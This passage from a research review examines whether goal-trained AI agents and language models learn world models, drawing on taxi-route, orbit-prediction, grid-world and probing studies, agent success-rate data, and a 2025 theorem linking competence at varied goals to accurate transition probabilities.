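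The researchers repeated this with a second learning algorithm and a larger, 7-billion-parameter model. PaW removed about a quarter of the remaining failures for the small model and about an eighth for the large one. This suggests that rewards for household tasks had left out useful information about the environment. The larger model may have gained less because it started with more knowledge, although two model sizes are too few to be sure.

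However, PaW doesn't train the network to predict transition probabilities. Suppose an action succeeds 70 per cent of the time. The standard training loss for language models is lowest when the network predicts success with probability 0.7. Lu, Lin and colleagues replaced it with a loss that gives less weight to surprising text, so that product names and random codes wouldn't dominate the training. Their loss pushes the predicted probability of the likelier outcome above 0.7, up to a cutoff beyond which the network stops learning from that outcome. The agent therefore learns which outcome is likelier, but not its probability. That may be enough for household tasks, but it isn't a world model in the sense of the 2025 theorem.

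Developers can also add variety by training one agent in many software environments, but this increases the total number of goals much faster than the number per environment. An agent trained on 1,000 code repositories with 50 tasks each would practise 50,000 tasks, but only 50 in any one repository. By comparison, the 2025 proof uses ten bets for a single transition. The theorem also doesn't apply to the whole collection as one environment, because it assumes that the agent can reach every state from every other, and work in one repository doesn't lead into the next.

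Some facts are the same in every repository, such as what the command to delete a file does, and all 50,000 tasks can help the agent learn them. Other facts are local, such as how often one project's test suite fails even though the code is correct, and at most 50 tasks can help it learn each of these. An agent trained this way may become very good at finding out local facts after it starts work in a repository, but the bets in the 2025 proof don't reward that.

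### What people ask for

Records of use can indicate which goals matter to people, even if developers don't train on them. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues analysed requests to Codex, OpenAI's tool for delegating coding and other work to AI agents. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and grew fastest outside software development. The share of individual users who made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose almost tenfold.

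People are asking for longer and more varied work, but hours of human effort don't measure depth in the theorem's sense. A request that takes eight hours of human effort may have a single condition for success, such as making a program pass its tests, which gives it a depth of 1.

Classifying requests by topic has a similar limitation. "Fix the failing test" and "update the sales figures" belong to different topics, but both may depend on the same fact about what happens when the agent saves a file. Two requests about slow servers would probably share a topic, although they may depend on the failure rates of two different machines. So goals spread evenly over many topics could still be strongly correlated, and goals concentrated in a few topics could reveal quite a lot about the agent's world model.

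To judge what a request reveals about an agent's world model, researchers would have to ask whether the best action depends on some probability. For "Upload these ten files", it doesn't if the agent can try again after every dropped connection. For "Upload these ten files over the fast connection if it will probably last, and otherwise use the slow one", it does, because the agent must compare the odds of two outcomes before it starts. Many people mean something like the second request when they write the first, since they would be annoyed if the agent took all night. But they seldom ask for the same upload at ten different levels of acceptable risk, and the proof requires that kind of gradation.

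People also reuse instructions, which narrows the range of goals further. Johnston and colleagues report that 26.6 per cent of Codex users use "skills", which are shareable instructions for complex workflows. A skill lets many people work in the same way, so it adds few new goals.

### Success that varies by task

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete the company's research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), between August and mid-October agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems and 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

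These figures don't determine the theorem's failure rate, which is relative to the best policy's success rate. If the best policy always produces working code, a success rate of 25 per cent means a failure rate of 0.75. If the best policy succeeds only half the time, the failure rate is 0.5. For a family that includes both kinds of work, the worst-case limit can't be below the higher of the agents' failure rates on the two kinds, however well they monitor training runs.

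Each percentage is also an average over many different tasks. With a success rate of 79 per cent on monitoring tasks, agents might succeed about four times in five at every task, or they might always succeed at about four-fifths of the tasks and always fail at the rest. In the second case, the worst-case failure rate is 1 even for monitoring.

If agents had a failure rate of 0.75 on the 2025 proof's own bets, estimating a probability of one half to within 0.05 under Theorem 1 would require competence up to depth 801, compared with 255 at a failure rate of 0.21. The later proofs that limit the failure rate to one half wouldn't cover such agents at any depth.

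Agents can satisfy an average-case condition even if they are bad at some kinds of task. If nine tasks in ten were monitoring and the tenth was serving code, the agents' mean failure rate would be 0.26, assuming the best policy always succeeds. With equal numbers of each, it would be 0.48. Agents that fail three-quarters of the time on serving code could have a mean failure rate of 0.05 only if that work made up at most one task in 15, and at that limit they would have to be perfect at everything else.

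In Hou and Zhao's results for π0.5, the mean failure rate depended heavily on the choice of tasks. With the same robot and the same knowledge, it was about 6 per cent on LIBERO's original tasks, 79 per cent on the new ones and 49 per cent on all 99 together. A claim that an agent has a low mean failure rate therefore means little unless it specifies the distribution of goals.

People also choose which tasks to give an agent. OpenAI reports that the success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October, but cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate. If they mostly delegate work they expect the agent to complete, the average success rate will be higher than it would be over a fixed family of goals.

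Of these tasks, monitoring is perhaps closest to the forecasts in Nayebi's average-case theorem for hidden states, because the agent has to judge from incomplete signs whether a training run is going wrong. But if the agent raises an alarm whenever the chance of trouble exceeds a fixed level, its decisions show only whether each chance is above that level.

### What pretraining adds

All of this may underestimate current language models, which write software, analyse data and answer questions in nearly every academic field. These abilities are hard to explain by instruction data alone. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A benchmark with a few dozen kinds of task can miss much of such a system's knowledge.

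Most of that knowledge comes from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, including error logs, repair manuals and accounts of what happened when people tried things. This text covers far more situations than any set of instructions, and nobody has to write a goal for each one.

Pretraining also rewards knowledge of probabilities more directly than most goals do. Suppose the collection contains many logs of a command that fails 30 per cent of the time. A model that gives failure a probability of one half has an average loss about 0.12 bits higher per log than a model that predicts 30 per cent. This excess loss shrinks to zero only as the prediction approaches the true rate. An agent that can retry the command has no comparable reason to learn the rate.

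A language model can also read a phrase such as "at most three successes" and do the arithmetic, so if it knows the probability, it can bet well without any training on bets. The case for applying the theorem is therefore stronger for language models than for robots or for agents that learn only from destinations, at least in environments that the training text describes well.

That last condition excludes a lot, because text mostly records actions people had reason to take and may contain little about the results of actions nobody would sensibly try. Text also can't include how often a private company's server fails. An agent can look up the failure rate or learn it by trying, but it can't bet reliably until it does.

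Later training on narrow goals can also weaken the link between what a model has learned and what it does. The robot models that ignored their instructions were built from vision-language models with broad pretraining, and Fang and colleagues suggest that training on robot data may have weakened their ability to use language. The models had been exposed to far more variety than their tabletop tasks contained, but in a familiar scene they mostly did the task they had been trained to do there.

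## Tests of world models in systems trained on sequences

Large pretrained models have seen so much text that it is hard to tell what any particular set of goals taught them. Some researchers have avoided this problem by training smaller networks from scratch on sequences from an environment the researchers understood completely. They could then check whether a network that was good at its training task had also learned how the environment works.

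### Taxi routes in Manhattan

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each training sequence consisted of an origin, a destination, a list of compass directions and an end-of-trip marker. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, learned to predict the next item and could then write out a whole route for a new origin-destination pair. Each pair is a reach goal, and the network has to plan the trip without feedback about where it is.

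The researchers trained three networks, each on a different kind of route. The first learned from the shortest routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides in early 2014. The second learned from the routes that were shortest after the researchers added random traffic delays. The third learned from random walks of up to 100 steps, which could start at any intersection. The researchers used each walk's endpoint as its destination, much as in hindsight experience replay.

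On new trips like those in training, 96 to 99 per cent of the networks' routes were valid, and 97 per cent of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. The researchers then measured whether the networks' knowledge of the streets was coherent. Two different routes to the same intersection, with the same final destination, should allow the same continuations. In a test they call compression, the researchers generated 30 continuations after one route and checked whether the network also accepted them after the other. The network accepted a continuation if it gave every turn a probability above 1 per cent, and a single rejection counted as a failure. A second measure, distinction recall, is the share of real differences between two situations that the network reproduces. For example, a left turn may be possible at one intersection but not at another.

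They also tested the networks with detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn that left the destination reachable.

| Training routes | Items in training data | Compression (best is 1) | Distinction recall (best is 1) | Valid routes, no detours | Detours at 1% of turns | At 10% | At 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 120 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
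| Shortest with random delays | 1.7 billion | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 4.7 billion | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The first network's routes averaged about 38 turns. With detours at 1 per cent of turns, roughly a third of trips of that length would include at least one detour, and 31 per cent of trips failed. So a single detour nearly always made this network fail.

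Distinction recall is a doubtful measure for the first two networks, because a driver with a perfect map who always took the shortest route would reject most legal turns and also score low. The low compression scores are harder to explain this way, because that driver would choose the same onward route from an intersection regardless of how they had reached it. But these scores depend on the cutoff for accepting a turn. With a cutoff of 0.01 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the random-walk network scored 0.79 for compression and 0.97 for distinction recall, so it may represent the streets more accurately than the table suggests.

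### A map with impossible streets

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. They asked for 6,400 trips between randomly chosen intersections and interpreted the routes in the network's favor. If a route was valid, their program drew the real streets. It added a false street only when the network took a turn that didn't exist, and it chose the false street that best fit the turns that followed.

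The map from the random-walk network included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others. With at most four streets leaving each intersection and none longer than half a mile, the program couldn't fit 1,987 of the 6,400 routes onto the map. As a control, the researchers took a set of correct routes and added random errors to the same number of routes as the network had got wrong. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors weren't just occasional mistakes by a system with a good map.

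The random trips also showed that the first results depended on how the researchers drew the origins and destinations. On the random trips, 25 per cent of the shortest-route network's answers were invalid, compared with 1 per cent on trips like those in training. The other two networks gave invalid answers on 35 and 20 per cent of the random trips. A perfect planner would complete every trip, so these percentages are also mean failure rates.

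### What the choice of routes left out

Manhattan's intersections form about 21 million ordered pairs, and the shortest-route network trained on 2.9 million of them, or 14 per cent. This is a very large goal family by the standards of reinforcement learning.

But the taxi data lack some of the most informative goals, because Vafa and colleagues removed trips between neighbouring intersections. For such a trip, the network would only have to name a direction and stop, and its answer would show that the street exists and where it leads. If a network gave the shortest route for every pair of intersections, including neighbours, one could work out the street map from its answers, except for any street that isn't the shortest way between its own ends. Longer trips also constrain the map, but each constrains several streets at once, and many use the same avenues.

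Shortest routes also never include a wrong turn, so a network trained on them never has to track its position after leaving the best route. The detours tested this ability. The random walks included all kinds of turns and gave the network much more training in it.

The random-walk network was also about 17 times larger than the shortest-route network and trained on 39 times as much data, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the routes. The network trained on delayed routes was as large as the random-walk network and had 14 times as much data as the shortest-route network, yet it coped with detours no better than the shortest-route network did. This suggests that the kind of route mattered more than network size or the amount of data, although the random-walk network still had nearly three times as much data as the delayed-route network.

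Vafa and colleagues found a similar result in Othello, comparing a network trained on tournament games with one trained on synthetic games. When they replaced 10 per cent of the moves with random legal ones, the tournament-trained network completed only 5 per cent of games legally, while the other completed 97 per cent. Strong players avoid most legal positions, just as the experts Nam and colleagues recorded avoided most combinations of position and action.

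### What a failed detour shows

The taxi results don't contradict the 2025 theorem, because each network failed some ordinary trips. The streets involve no chance, so a network that always picks its most probable turn has a failure rate of either 0 or 1 on a given trip. Each network's worst-case failure rate was therefore 1, and the theorem guarantees nothing about an agent with that rate.

The results are as expected if the theorem is true. A network with a poor map has to fail somewhere in a sufficiently varied family of goals, and here the failures came on detours. A counterexample to the theorem would be an agent that made good bets at every threshold without an accurate model, which the proof rules out.

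The detours are still good evidence about the networks themselves. If a network had an accurate map and used it, it would find its way after a wrong turn. But the failure doesn't show whether the network lost track of its position or tracked it correctly but couldn't plan a route from there. Restarting it with the new intersection as its origin would help separate these cases. If it then found a good route, the problem would lie in tracking its position.

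### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

A network can also predict its environment very accurately but generalise badly to new questions about it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions. Its one-step errors were about 6,000 times smaller than those from assuming the planets stayed still.

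The researchers then tested whether the network would use Newtonian mechanics when it learned a new task. They gave it the gravitational force at 1 per cent of the points along the orbits of our solar system and trained it briefly to predict the rest, but its predictions were poor. They repeated the test on thousands of simulated systems, then used a program to search for the formula that best fitted the network's predictions. For five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, three of which didn't contain the distance between the planet and the star. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

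The network may not have needed to learn the planets' masses, but that would explain only some of its failures. In these simulations a planet has at most a five-hundredth of its star's mass, so its mass hardly affects its orbit, although the force on it is proportional to its mass. Testing the network on forces is then like asking the corridor robot for a probability that none of its goals depended on. This doesn't explain the results for our own solar system, where the researchers had scaled the forces within each orbit so that only the planet's position mattered. The network also failed when they trained it on pairs of bodies with similar masses.

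Under the theorem's definition, the network has a good world model for the orbits it trained on, because it predicts the next state accurately. Vafa and colleagues also require the network to rely on the underlying state when it learns a new task from a few examples. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, and it doesn't apply to the orbit network anyway, because that network only predicts orbits and has no actions or goals.

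One of their other environments is very close to the deterministic corridor. A token moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of up to five positions, and the network predicts a legal next move. A transformer did this perfectly for five positions, which requires tracking the token's position. The researchers then gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the network on 100 examples. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, it scored only 0.48 for giving the same label to different histories that ended at the same position. It also tended to confuse positions with the same legal moves. So the network must have had information about the position, but it often didn't use it for the new task.

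### A reply to the orbit study

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the orbit network failed because of its design. The network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so at first it had no information about which bins were close together. Even after training, the best linear fit from its internal codes for the bins to their true positions explained only 86 per cent of the variation in position. A network needs accurate positions to calculate distances and forces.

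The researchers used continuous coordinates instead and added noise to the training inputs so that small errors wouldn't build up. When the network could see only the last two positions, its internal activity explained 99.9 per cent of the variation in the force. When it could see the last 100 positions, its activity encoded the shape of the orbit's ellipse instead, and explained only about 90 per cent of the variation in the force. The network with the longer memory also made better predictions.

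This shows that the same prediction task can lead to different internal solutions. With only two positions, it is convenient to calculate the third from the force, whereas a longer history makes it easier to fit an ellipse. But the test was easier than the original one, since every simulated star had the same mass and the force depended only on the planet's position. The result also shows only that the force is present in the network's activity. A network might still fail to use it in a new task, as the transformer in the line environment failed to use the token's position.

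### Frontier models in unfamiliar environments

Vafa and colleagues also gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the orbits of five planets and ten force values for each, without telling the models that the values were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the remaining points were poor. A test on five orbits is weak evidence, and these models are now several generations old.

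*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test of models as agents. Its benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds, including simple games and simulations of plant growth. The agent first explores a world without any goal or reward, and can reset it any number of times. It then takes one of three tests: choosing which of six options correctly fills in a hidden part of a scene, detecting when one of the world's rules changes, or making part of the grid match a given pattern.

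This design avoids a weakness of ordinary benchmarks, in which an agent can memorise what earns a reward. Detecting a rule change is especially informative because the agent has to know what would have happened under the old rule. But each world has only three tests, and none requires the agent to compare probabilities that differ only slightly. In the 17 worlds that involve chance, an agent could pass all three without accurately estimating any transition probability.

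The researchers tested 517 people and five models: the three above, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version of Qwen3. People did better than the models in every world and on every type of test. However, the human score for each problem was the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, while each model had one attempt, so the comparison exaggerates the gap.

The models also explored differently from people, who spent about a quarter of their actions resetting the world or waiting to see what would happen. None of the models spent more than 7 per cent of their actions this way, and Claude 4 Sonnet never reset the world in 31 of the 43 environments. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, as if running an experiment again. Warrier and colleagues think this helped people learn the rules, but say they haven't shown that it did.

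A search found no AutumnBench results for later models, but the general conclusion that frontier models are bad at learning how unfamiliar worlds work is now out of date. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules the player has to discover by playing. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 7.78 per cent in July 2026, GPT-6 scored 99.95 per cent in September, and GPT-6.2 scored 100 per cent in November. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 99.09 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72 per cent. Some other recent models still do very badly at these games, such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose October version scored 5.81 per cent.

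These scores show that the best agents can learn enough about a new world to win a game in it, a skill that the bets in the 2025 proof don't measure. But a perfect score doesn't show that the agent learned rules it didn't need in order to win.

### Offering the proof's bets to a language model

The most direct test of the theorem's relevance would be to offer its either-or goals to a language model and estimate transition probabilities from the answers. Searches up to December 2026 found no study that had done this, or that had offered these choices to an agent trained on ordinary goals. The agents in the earlier extraction experiments had learned from random steps.

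The theory has moved closer to language models, however. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) adapts the proof to abstract actions, each of which may take many small steps, and still uses the same kind of bet.

Such a test would be fairly easy to write in English. For example, an investigator could let a coding agent run an unreliable test suite 200 times and then ask it to bet on whether at most three of the next ten runs will pass. The investigator would have to withhold the pass rate, because otherwise the bet would test only the agent's arithmetic, and stop the agent from running more trials before it bet. If the 200 results were still in the agent's context, the bet would show what it had learned from them. To test what it had learned in training, the investigator would need to choose an environment the agent already knew and give it no new experience.

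A language model can also state its estimate of a probability, which most trained agents can't do. This matters because its choices may not match its stated estimates. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) tested stated estimates in a simulated coding task with 46 states. Claude Opus 5.5 read a one-page description and estimated the probabilities of each move's outcomes. When a standard planning program used these estimates to choose the moves, the task took an average of 29.94 minutes, exactly the same as with the true probabilities.

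When Claude Opus 5.5 chose the moves itself with a quick judgement, the time rose to 32.96 minutes. Its choices matched those of the program that used the true probabilities in only 54 per cent of states. Claude Opus 5, an older model that reasoned about each choice, did slightly better, at 32.21 minutes and 59 per cent. An investigator who relied on the choices would therefore have underestimated how well the model could describe its environment.

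Slightly wrong probabilities often lead to the same decisions, so the equal costs don't prove that the estimates were accurate. Claude had also written the simulated environment, including its probabilities, so its estimates may have been unusually accurate. Nearly half of the quick choices differed but the cost rose by only 10 per cent, so many of the differing choices probably had little effect. Still, the experiment is a clear example of a model that has useful knowledge and doesn't fully use it when it acts.

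### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also look for unused knowledge with a probe, which is a simple program trained to predict some fact about the environment from a network's internal activations. If the probe succeeds on new sequences, the activations contain that fact in an accessible form. Zhu cites the Othello network mentioned earlier as evidence that networks can develop representations of the world without being explicitly trained to.

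A probe identified the current intersection from the activations of the shortest-route taxi network 91 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for an untrained network. For the random-walk network the figure was 99 per cent. These networks therefore usually encoded their position on ordinary trips, even though the map implied by their routes contained many impossible streets. A probe for the current position doesn't test whether a network represents the transitions that make up the map. Applying the same probe after a detour would show whether the network still encoded its position.

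As Vafa and colleagues point out, a probe can't show which facts in the activations the network uses. The results can depend on how the researcher describes the state. In Othello, for example, probing for black and white pieces gives different results from probing for the current player's pieces and the opponent's. The researcher also has to know what to look for, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge about their own search for forces.

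A better test would change the part of the activations that seems to represent a fact and check whether the agent's choices change to match. If researchers altered the representation of how often a move fails, an agent that relied on it should switch its bets at a different threshold. This test would combine the proof's bets with evidence from inside the network, and it could distinguish an agent that doesn't represent a probability from one that represents it but doesn't use it.
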